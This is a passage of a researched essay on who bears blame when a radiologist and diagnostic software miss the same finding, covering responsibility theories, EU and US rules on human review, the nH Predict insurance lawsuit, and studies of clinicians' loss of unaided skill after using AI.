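Vignettes leave out much of what happens in court. The mock jurors in the *Nature Health* study read a summary, but real jurors may see the scan itself after someone has pointed out the abnormality. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that it is then hard to persuade jurors to excuse a trained specialist for missing it. Evidence that the software also missed the bleed might help the radiologist more in a real trial, because it would remind jurors that the bleed was not obvious beforehand.

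The percentages also describe individuals, whereas juries decide as a group. If 50% of people side with the patient, a majority of 12 people picked at random would side with the patient 39% of the time. If 72.9% of people do, the figure rises to 92%. Verdicts could therefore differ more than individual opinions do, though these figures aren't forecasts, because real jurors discuss the case and may need to agree unanimously.

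Who judges the case also matters. Tacconelli and colleagues note that German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The German physicians in their study rated decisions 0.67 points more reasonable on average than US laypeople did. According to Penn State, most malpractice cases settle privately, without a court's decision.

In August 2025, a Miami jury divided fault between a driver and Tesla for a fatal 2019 crash that happened while Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, was assisting him. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reported that jurors found the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. As in Awad and colleagues' experiments, the person received more of the blame.

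Although the driver shared the blame, he was not a defendant and would not pay his share of the $129 million in compensation, according to Reuters' *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash* (2025). Tesla owed its third of that sum plus $200 million in punitive damages, although Marquette Law School cautioned that the award might not survive an appeal.

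## Whether a shared error excuses the reviewer in ethics and law

Surveys and verdicts show whom people blame, but people can blame the wrong person. When a radiologist and the software both miss the same bleed, people make three main arguments about who deserves the blame. One is that the software's miss excuses the radiologist. Another is that it doesn't, because the radiologist was there to catch the software's mistakes. The third is that the hospital that paired them is at fault.

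### What the tool's miss proves

The case for excusing the radiologist is that a bleed the software also missed was probably hard to see. Nobody deserves blame for missing something that a careful person would also have missed.

This argument is more convincing if the radiologist read the scan independently. In the earlier example, 10% of scans are hard, and readers misread 50% of the hard scans and 5% of the easy ones. Suppose the software has the same error rates and finds the same scans hard. If the radiologist misreads a scan, there is a 53% chance that it was a hard one. If the software independently misreads it too, the chance rises to 92%. But if the radiologist only copied the software, there was only one independent reading, and the chance is still 53%.

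The scan is hard but possible to read correctly, since half of the radiologists in this example would have done so. Real software may also perform poorly on scans that people find easy.

The software's miss is therefore evidence that the bleed was hard to see, but not an excuse in itself. A hospital can get better evidence by mixing the scan with others and giving them to several competent radiologists who don't know the outcome. If most of them miss the bleed, the original radiologist has a good excuse, whatever the software did.

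### What the reviewer is there to do

The argument against excusing the radiologist is that catching the software's misses is part of the job. A lifeguard can't excuse a drowning by saying that the swimmer couldn't swim, because lifeguards are there partly to rescue people who can't swim.

This means reviewers can't excuse a missed bleed just because the software found nothing, but they may still be excused if they searched properly and the bleed wasn't visible, because a duty to check carefully doesn't require them to find every bleed.

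UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) describes a commentary by the physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman on what clinicians must still take responsibility for. They accept that AI can match or beat doctors at some diagnostic tasks. But choosing a treatment means deciding which risks a particular patient should take, and many patients have other illnesses, or goals, that the clinical trials didn't cover. Good doctors therefore sometimes depart from the textbook treatment. Someone has to take responsibility for that decision, and Parsons and Rodman argue that AI can't because it has nothing to lose.

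They add that a clinician owns a decision only if the clinician "still reasons about" it and has a stake in the outcome. By that standard, a hospital can't make a radiologist own a decision just by putting their name on the report. Like the sign-off that the Linux kernel project requires for contributed code, a signature establishes who must explain an error but not whether that person deserves blame. The argument also fits treatment better than detection, because whether a bleed is present doesn't depend on the patient's goals.

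### When the organisation made the error likely

Suppose a hospital knows that its software and its radiologists both tend to miss faint bleeds. The check it has set up is then weakest where patients most need it. The hospital could add a second radiologist for high-risk patients or buy different software, but a radiologist working through a list of scans can do neither.

An organisation can also encourage reviewers to defer to an AI system. Tech Policy Press argues that time pressure, productivity targets and approval from managers can make it rational for staff to rely on it.

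The hospital might reply that it didn't know about the common weakness, since few hospitals have counted their shared errors. That defence is poor if the hospital never tried to find out, but better if it ran an audit too small to give a clear answer.

A shared weakness also doesn't prove that the hospital chose badly. Suppose its radiologists missed 10 bleeds a year working alone and now miss 6 with the software. Even if all 6 are shared errors, patients are better off. The hospital is at fault only if it could reasonably have found an arrangement that missed fewer.

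### Four reviewers who pass the same error

Philosophers usually set two conditions for moral responsibility. The control condition is that the person could have acted differently in a way that mattered. The knowledge condition is that the person knew, or should have known, what they were doing and what might follow. Ignorance excuses people only if they aren't to blame for it.

Suppose four radiologists sign off the same scan and miss the same bleed.

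| Reviewer | Control | Knowledge | Excused? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked independently and missed it | Could search carefully, but couldn't make a faint bleed visible | Saw no sign of a bleed | Yes, if the search was competent |
| Deferred to the software | Could have searched | Knew that they had not searched | No |
| Knew that the software misses this kind of bleed | Could have searched harder for it | Knew what to look for | Only if they did search for it |
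| Had thirty seconds per scan | Couldn't search properly | Probably knew that the time was too short | Largely, unless they could have objected and didn't |

If a radiologist defers to software that missed a bleed too faint for anyone to see, reading the scan would have made no difference, so the radiologist isn't responsible for the patient's injury. But signing off a scan without reading it is still wrong, and would have been just as wrong if the scan had been normal. A radiologist may also defer without realising it, by cutting a search short because the software marked nothing, and is then less to blame than one who knowingly accepts the software's result without checking.

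A radiologist who learned about the software's weakness faces more blame than one who never bothered to. This may seem unfair, but if the hospital had circulated a warning, both should have known. A radiologist who knows of a weakness can also report it, and if the hospital then changes nothing, it can no longer say that it didn't know.

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, point out that a human in the loop can't always intervene. The person may not understand the system, may be unable to follow every step, or may be too slow. They also suggest treating judgement as a finite resource. A radiologist who spent thirty seconds on each scan would read 960 in an eight-hour shift, and if judgement is finite, it is doubtful that anyone could exercise it that many times a day.

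Whoever set the pace is mostly to blame for the rushed reading, but the radiologist still decides whether to sign. A radiologist who could have marked the scan as unread and chose not to is more to blame than one who had already complained or would have lost their job for refusing.

### The responsibility gap

In *The Responsibility Gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that sometimes nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because one of them can predict and control what it does. But a learning machine forms its own rules from experience, so neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict its behaviour. Matthias concluded that it would be unfair to hold them responsible for what they couldn't foresee or control, and that society must therefore give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm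 they cause.

When a human reviewer makes the final decision, someone seems to be responsible for any error. But there may be no one responsible if a radiologist searched the image competently and the software failed in a way nobody could have predicted.

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The Risks of Autonomous Machines*, reply that there is no such gap in responsibility. They argue that some harm is nobody's fault, as with many ordinary accidents, and that otherwise the blame belongs to the people who designed, built or regulated the machine. This is persuasive for diagnostic software, because its maker can't predict which bleeds it will miss but can measure how many it misses and decide whether that is safe enough. Wood and Rebera similarly argue that people can use a system responsibly without fully understanding it, as long as they have good judgement and know enough about what it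 does.

Kiener (2024) argues in *AI and Responsibility: No Gap, but Abundance* that the difficulty is having many responsible people instead of none. This fits the view that several people can each be fully responsible for the same harm. Suppose a nurse and a pharmacist must both check a dose, both sign without looking, and the patient receives an overdose. Either could have prevented it. If the pharmacist's failure halved the nurse's blame, ten more careless checkers would leave each of them with almost none, which is absurd.

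On this view, a radiologist who deferred to the AI tool and a manager who rewarded deferring can each be fully to blame. But the people responsible have to divide the compensation between them, because the patient's loss is a fixed sum.

The practical drawback is that everyone involved can point to somebody else who was also responsible. Kiener accepts that this makes responsibility hard to deal with. The view also doesn't extend responsibility to anyone who doesn't meet the conditions for it, so the radiologist who searched competently is still excused.

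### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, worried more about responsibility falling on the wrong person than about it disappearing. She argued that a human operator can take the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it, which protects the system's reputation. She compared this to the way a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples included the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. In both, she argued, attention focused more on the operators' mistakes than on how the automated systems had shaped what they could know and do.

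When a radiologist has thirty seconds per scan, the hospital still gets a signature on every report, and the radiologist who signed is the easiest person to blame for an error.

One reply is that the operator is sometimes at fault. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the safety driver had been distracted by a phone and had failed to watch the road. It also found that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly and had not adequately addressed their tendency to become complacent. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Both deserved blame, so the crumple zone is still a reasonable description of the outcome of the criminal case.

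Another reply is that in some of the experiments on blame, participants held the machine's manufacturer more liable than its user. The risk that the user becomes a moral crumple zone varies by case and is greatest where the user formally had the final say.

### Negligence and the standard of care

Courts ask narrower questions in a negligence claim. The patient generally has to prove that the radiologist owed them a duty of care, fell below the professional standard and caused harm by doing so. The duty is rarely disputed when the radiologist has reported on the patient's scan.

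The legal standard is reasonable competence, not perfection. In England, the *Bolam* ruling of 1957 protects doctors who follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. The *Bolitho* ruling of 1997 added that this opinion must stand up to logical analysis. In the United States, the standard varies by state, but courts usually compare a specialist with reasonably careful specialists in the same field and rely on expert witnesses.

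Under either approach, the software's miss may be evidence that the bleed was hard to see, but it is not a defence by itself. A radiologist who searched competently has probably met the standard. One who deferred to the software has probably breached it, but might still win the case if a competent search would also have missed the bleed, because the breach would then have caused no harm. A radiologist who knew of the software's weakness would have to show that they allowed for it in their search.

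A heavy caseload doesn't necessarily lower the standard of care, but it gives the patient a reason to sue the hospital, which can be liable for running an unsafe system of work. An employer is usually also liable for its employees' negligence.

The standard may also change as AI spreads. If competent radiologists come to rely on software for some tasks, doing so may become acceptable practice. But common practice isn't a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court found tugboat owners at fault for not having working radios that could have warned of a storm, even though most tugs lacked them. A court could likewise decide that a whole profession had become too willing to accept its software's output.

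Those court rulings predate modern AI, and commentators disagree about how well they fit it. Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, argued that AI strains negligence law because users often can't foresee its errors or may be unable to respond in time. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, are more optimistic, writing that existing law already covers developers through product liability, organisations that use AI through negligence, and individual users through contributory negligence. The last label is misleading for reviewers because contributory negligence usually concerns people whose carelessness contributed to their own injury, whereas a radiologist who harms a patient faces an ordinary negligence claim.

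### European rules on human review

EU legislation mostly places its duties on companies and organisations, not on individual reviewers.

| Rule | What it requires | Who must comply | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 | Measures to support staff's knowledge of AI | Providers and deployers | 2 February 2025 (amended in 2026) |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Design that lets people oversee a high-risk system effectively | Providers | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
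| AI Act, Article 26 | Overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Deployers | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Limits on significant decisions based solely on automated processing | Organisations that control the personal data | 25 May 2018 |
| Revised Product Liability Directive | Compensation for harm from defective products, including software | Manufacturers and some other suppliers | 9 December 2026 |

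In the AI Act, a provider develops or supplies a system and a deployer uses it. The European Union postponed Articles 14 and 26 in 2026, so they do not apply yet. They are due to apply in 2027 to uses such as hiring, education and credit scoring, and in 2028 to AI in products already covered by other EU safety legislation, including many medical devices. A European radiologist with thirty seconds per scan therefore can't yet rely on Article 26 to demand better support.

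The delay may last longer for systems already in use on the relevant date, which are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendments allow the European Commission to limit Article 14 for some products whose own safety legislation gives equivalent protection. Article 4 already applies, but it doesn't require organisations to guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level of knowledge.

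Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) say the Act appears to be the first EU legislation to name a cognitive bias. They see a mismatch because the provider has this duty but the deployer controls many of the causes, such as workload and training. They argue that deployers should share the duty and that providers should have to take measures that reduce the bias, not just warn about it. This is their interpretation, and Article 26 does not mention automation bias.

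They also expect the duty to be hard to enforce, because a single decision rarely proves that someone was biased. Experts could check when a reviewer opened and approved each case. Those records would expose a radiologist who spent thirty seconds on each scan, but they might not distinguish one who searched independently from one who stared at the image for six minutes and then deferred to the tool.

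GDPR Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. It has exceptions for contracts, consent and legislation with suitable safeguards. Having an employee approve each decision may not be enough to avoid the rule.

A December 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for a company that supplies scores to argue that only its client makes the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had made this argument in a case where a lender refused someone a loan after receiving its score. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it.

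Laux and Ruschemeier read the ruling as applying even where the person making the final decision has real power to depart from the tool's output. On that reading, an organisation could comply with the AI Act's oversight rules and still breach Article 22 of the GDPR because its staff nearly always follow the tool. The case was about whether a decision counted as automated, so it didn't settle whether a loan officer who defers to the tool is personally to blame.

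The revised Product Liability Directive covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can presume a defect or a causal link in some cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. One missed bleed doesn't prove a defect, because nobody is entitled to expect software to find every bleed.

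If the software was defective, however, the fact that the radiologist also missed the bleed doesn't reduce what its maker owes the patient. The maker can try to recover part of the money from the hospital or the radiologist under national law. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, so it wouldn't help someone who was wrongly refused a loan because of a faulty tool.

### US rules on insurance denials

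Some US rules explicitly require a clinician to make or review a decision. They matter most for health insurers, which use software to help decide whether care is medically necessary.

Many older Americans choose private plans, called Medicare Advantage, in place of traditional Medicare. Federal regulations require a physician or another health professional with suitable expertise to review a plan's decision before it denies care as medically unnecessary. In 2024, the agency that runs Medicare told insurers that they could use algorithms to help make these decisions but must base each one on the individual patient's circumstances.

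Some states have their own rules for other health plans. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or other qualified health professional to deny care on medical grounds. Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, also requires the insurer's medical director to exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on a recommendation from another source.

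A doctor who approves a tool's denial in one second has arguably satisfied a rule that a doctor must make the decision, but it would be much harder to say that the doctor had exercised independent judgement.

### The nH Predict case

The best-known US lawsuit about this kind of review, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, began in November 2023 in a Minnesota federal court. It concerns nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. The tool compares a patient with about six million others and predicts how many days of care the patient should need after leaving hospital (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*).

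Gene Lokken broke his leg and ankle in 2022, at age 91. According to Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The plaintiffs allege that the company used nH Predict to deny care that doctors considered necessary.

Potter explains that the 90% error rate news reports often give for nH Predict is an allegation based on the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals, which are very weak evidence about the other 9,980. The true error rate could be much lower, because patients with strong cases may have been more likely to appeal.

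Potter also reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted length, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. On a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If this account is right, staff had a strong reason to follow the tool even when they disagreed with it, and much of the responsibility for shared errors would belong to the company.

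UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing. According to Killoran and Park, it maintains that nH Predict served only as a guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision. In UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, the company denied nearly all the allegations and any liability, but admitted that it had not covered the services Lokken received after the denial.

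The court has not decided who is right. It has made several rulings on which claims can continue and what evidence UnitedHealth must hand over:

- In February 2025, as Clough (2025), in *UnitedHealth Can't Escape All Claims In AI Denial Suit*, reported, the judge allowed claims for breach of contract to proceed. Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025) notes that federal Medicare law overrode several of the other claims.
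- In September 2025, the court refused to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' cases.
- On 9 March 2026, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, the court ordered UnitedHealthcare to hand over a wide range of documents. Becker's Hospital Review's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reported that these did not include the tool's source code.

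The March order mentioned a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. That is circumstantial evidence that the tool influenced decisions, but it doesn't show how many of the extra denials were wrong.

The remaining claims depend on the wording of the insurance plans. Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* explains that the plans said clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The main question is therefore whether UnitedHealth kept that promise, not whether nH Predict was accurate or a particular reviewer was careless. The company could be in breach even if the tool was accurate, provided it had replaced the clinicians, while a mistaken denial might not break the promise if a clinician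 had really made the decision.

In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that members overpaid for their insurance because they didn't get the review process they had paid for. On 1 September 2026, the court allowed UnitedHealth to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices filed with a regulator. The named defendants are three companies, so the case will not directly decide whether any individual reviewer is liable.

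The case is three years old but still at an early stage. In its September answer, UnitedHealth noted that the court had not certified a class, which would let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of other members. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to request certification and expected the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Those dates may have moved, because Elkins later extended a deadline for the plaintiffs' experts and asked both sides to propose changes to the other deadlines.

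Potter writes that, according to the complaint in a separate case against the insurer Cigna, a system called PxDx let the company's doctors deny claims in batches at about one a second. That case has not reached trial either. The schedule in *Minute Order* (Drozd, 2026) gives Cigna until 23 December 2026 to oppose class certification.

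## Loss of unaided skill after working with AI

A radiologist who has become worse at finding bleeds unaided may fall below the legal standard of competence when the software misses one. Bainbridge predicted this kind of decline in skill but did not measure it. Researchers have since tried to measure it, mostly by studying doctors who look for growths in the bowel.

Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, reported a survey of US health workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses feared losing skills by relying too much on AI. The American Medical Association's survey put the figure for physicians at 28%, so the answers probably depend heavily on how the question is worded and who responds.

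### How a skill fades

People keep a skill by using it, finding out whether they were right and correcting their mistakes. *Ontological deskilling* describes the concern that clinicians who delegate a task to an automated system lose the chance to do this.

Staff can lose feedback on their unaided skill even when they do the same amount of work. If a radiologist sees the software's marks before reading a scan, they never learn whether they would have found a bleed alone. Reading the scan first lets them learn each time whether their reading agrees with the software's.

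Working with a tool can also change how people search. In a 2025 letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across bowel images when AI was marking possible growths. They argue that doctors start looking for the marks instead of the growths. If doctors keep this habit when the software is off, they will search too little of the image, without marks to guide them. But the experiment measured eye movements only while people were using AI, so it can't show whether the habit persists.

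### Lost ability or less effort

A doctor who finds fewer growths without the AI tool may have lost the ability to see them or may be trying less hard. The patient is worse off either way, but practice can rebuild a lost ability, while a doctor who is trying less hard may need only a reminder that the tool is off.

To separate the two, researchers could show doctors recorded examinations containing 100 known growths, before and after some months of working with the tool. Each time, the doctors would do one test under ordinary conditions and another with a strong incentive to search as carefully as possible. The figures below are invented.

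| Growths found without the tool | Before | After, if only effort fell | After, if ability fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditions | 80 | 70 | 70 |
| Strong incentive to be careful | 84 | 84 | 74 |

The two explanations predict different results only when doctors are trying their hardest. A changed search habit could look like either one, because a doctor may try hard and still look in too few places. The researchers should therefore record eye movements as well. They would also need to assign doctors at random to work with or without the tool, since scores can change over a few months for other reasons.

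### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, looking for adenomas, which are growths that can become cancerous. The adenoma detection rate is the percentage of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with better prevention of bowel cancer.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The software marked possible growths on the screen. As part of a trial, it was on some days and off on others, so the endoscopists still did some colonoscopies without it. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience.

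The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months or so before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after its arrival, to give the endoscopists time to get used to it.

| | Before AI arrived | Afterwards, AI off | Afterwards, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
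| Found at least one adenoma | 226 | 145 | 186 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points after the software was introduced (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patient's age group, sex and any alarm symptoms, such as weight loss, the odds of finding an adenoma without AI were 31% lower than before (odds ratio 0.69). The rate with AI was also lower than the original rate, although chance could explain that difference.

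Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people come to rely on AI tools and become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when working without them. This explanation describes lower effort at least as well as lost ability, although the paper's title uses the word "deskilling".

The endoscopists still did nearly half of the later colonoscopies without AI, an average of 34 each compared with 42 before, so it would be surprising if these experts had lost the skill through disuse in three months. Venet Osmani, an AI researcher quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, questioned whether such experienced doctors could lose a skill so quickly and suggested that they might just have changed their habits.

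If the fall is real, it also affects how to read earlier trials of AI in colonoscopy. Anyone who looked only at the later period would conclude that AI raised detection from 22.4% to 25.3%. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some trials may have exaggerated AI's benefit in this way, because using AI had made doctors worse at the unaided colonoscopies used for comparison. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial had already used AI.

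### Other explanations for the fall

The adenoma detection rate depends on how many patients have adenomas as well as on the endoscopist's skill. Suppose endoscopists find an adenoma in 80% of the patients who have one. If the share of patients with adenomas falls from 35.5% to 28%, the detection rate will fall from 28.4% to 22.4% with no change in skill.

The mix of patients changed during the study. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the centres introduced AI to 1,382 afterwards. Patients examined without AI in the later period were slightly younger, and more of them were men.

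These measured differences explain almost none of the fall, since adjusting for them moved the odds ratio only from 0.70 to 0.69. But the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of patients, and those from the waiting list may have differed in ways that nobody recorded. Zhou adds that it is unclear from the paper whether the trial had randomly assigned all the later patients who were examined without AI.

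Osmani suggested that the heavier workload could have left doctors tired or short of time. This is possible, but the extra colonoscopies partly replaced screening, so the total workload may have risen much less than the figures indicate. The study also has no data on withdrawal time, the time an endoscopist spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out. Shorter times would have suggested that the doctors were hurrying.

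The fall also varied widely between centres:

| Centre | Before AI arrived | Afterwards, AI off | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

In UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick*, the gastroenterologist Shazia Siddique takes the larger falls at the best centres as a sign that the best performers are most at risk of deskilling. Budzyń and colleagues note that this pattern could be regression to the mean. A centre with an unusually high rate in one three-month period has probably had some luck, and will tend to do less well in the next. That could explain why rates fell furthest at the best centres, but not why they fell at all four, unless rates were unusually high overall in the first period.

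Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, find genuine skill loss hard to reconcile with the study's other results, because neither the number of adenomas per colonoscopy nor the number of advanced adenomas fell significantly. The first result is weak evidence against skill loss, because adenomas per colonoscopy fell by about 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43, and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.071). The detection rate fell by almost the same proportion.

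Advanced adenomas stayed level at about 0.06 per colonoscopy, and the endoscopists found 6 cancers before and 8 afterwards. Siddique explains that cancers and large growths are easier to see. A doctor who searched less carefully would probably miss small adenomas first, so the study gives little reason to think that the endoscopists were missing more cancers.

### Later studies of colonoscopy

Two later studies found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each endoscopist worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

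| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After giving up AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate without AI changed significantly. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. If so, the Polish endoscopists had probably become less careful or changed their habits, since a lost ability would take practice to recover.

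However, the experienced Norwegians found no more growths with AI than without it. They may never have relied on it, in which case they had no reason to get worse. The result is also too imprecise to rule out a loss. The 95% confidence interval for the experienced group's odds ratio of 0.93 runs from 0.76 to 1.12, which is compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The less experienced endoscopists were still learning during the study, which could have hidden any harm from AI.

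*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,712 patients over three years at a Japanese centre. Half of the examination rooms had AI, so the endoscopists worked both with and without it. Their detection rate without AI did not decline. Those who were good at finding adenomas before AI was introduced seemed to improve. Okumura's reply to critics, *Reply to Henry and East*, suggests they may have learned from the software, but three years is also long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons.

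In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, the critics Henry and East (2026) point out that the endoscopists found 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it, in groups of equal size. They suggest that AI may distract endoscopists with trivial growths. Okumura answers that these cancers averaged about 2 cm across, so AI would hardly have affected whether doctors saw them, and that the patients probably differed. Whoever is right, a colonoscopy counts as a success in the detection rate if it finds a single tiny adenoma, so a steady rate could hide a decline in how well doctors search for more dangerous growths.

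The Polish study remains the main evidence of deskilling from medical AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found no other direct evidence. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe the study as hypothesis-generating in their reply to letters about it. The original paper calls for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work both with and without AI, in random order. No such trial appears to have reported results by December 2026.

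### What airline pilots kept and lost

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors have. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. Only two said they ever practised flying with all the main automatic aids off. Even so, the pilots mostly kept to their assigned course, height and speed when flying this way, with some lapses in the busiest phase of flight.

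The pilots did much worse at keeping track of where they were and what to do next. Without the computer that normally handles navigation, only one pilot completed the flight without a significant error. Three descended below the minimum height for the approach, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning a landing.

Casner and colleagues also secretly disabled the warnings and then made instruments fail. The pilots nearly always noticed the failures, but about a third did not compare a faulty altimeter or heading indicator with the working ones. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 of the 16 pilots followed the readings until the stall warning went off. The pilots found it easier to notice a problem than to diagnose it, and diagnosis is the part of the job that matters most when automation fails.

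Pilots whose minds wandered more during the test made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that some pilots had stopped following the flight closely when the computer was navigating, and so lost the skill. But they tested each pilot only once, so they can't show that anyone had got worse at navigating. The inattentive pilots may always have been worse at it.

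Casner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots to fly by instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots had kept most of their hand-eye skills but had become significantly worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of the flight.

A radiologist's skill is hard to place in either of these categories. Moving the eyes across a scan in a practised pattern resembles the instrument scanning that pilots retained, but deciding whether a faint shadow is a bleed is closer to diagnosing a failed instrument.

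### Accountants who lost their software

Skill loss can stay hidden for years while a tool works well. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes a Finnish company whose accountants had used a program for more than a decade to handle fixed assets, such as equipment that loses value over time. The program, which did not use AI, calculated this loss of value under accounting and tax rules, which differ, and filled in the tax forms. In 2015, the company replaced it with a general accounting system that left much of this work to the accountants.

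The accountants had trouble saying which features the new system needed, because they hadn't known everything the old one did. Managers left out one function because they considered it a luxury. The accountants later found that the balance sheet didn't add up, because nobody had made a necessary adjustment for two years.

They recovered by studying the rules, copying the old program's tax form into a spreadsheet and writing manuals together. They also paid the old program's maker for advice on the hardest cases.

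This evidence is detailed but narrow. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues could interview only three people who had used both systems, and nobody had tested their skills beforehand. One of the three had never done the work by hand, so she had no skill to lose. Some of the trouble also came from not keeping up with the tax rules, rather than from forgetting how to do the work. The accountants had paid little attention to rule changes because they knew the software's maker would build them in.

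### When losing a skill is acceptable

Some skills may not be worth keeping. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter responding to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation" to "deskilling". An endoscopist who no longer has to watch every frame for growths could focus more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. The Polish study didn't measure whether this happened.

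Evidence from older tools is somewhat reassuring. Margondai and colleagues cite two analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which using calculators improved pupils' mathematical skills. They add that AI may differ because it can take over reasoning as well as calculation. Calculators are also so reliable that people seldom need to catch their mistakes.

van de Sande and colleagues argue that reallocation becomes unsafe when institutions fail to preserve the skills that people need if the automation is absent, degraded or misleading.

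Whether an organisation can cope without the tool depends partly on how often the tool is unavailable. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 28% of patients before they get a tool and in 33% with it, but in only 22% when it is unavailable. They will find adenomas in more patients overall than before if the tool is available more than 55% of the time, because the 5-point gain with the tool then outweighs the 6-point loss without it. But the Polish figures, taken at face value, show no gain to offset the loss, since the endoscopists found adenomas less often even with AI than they had before it was introduced.

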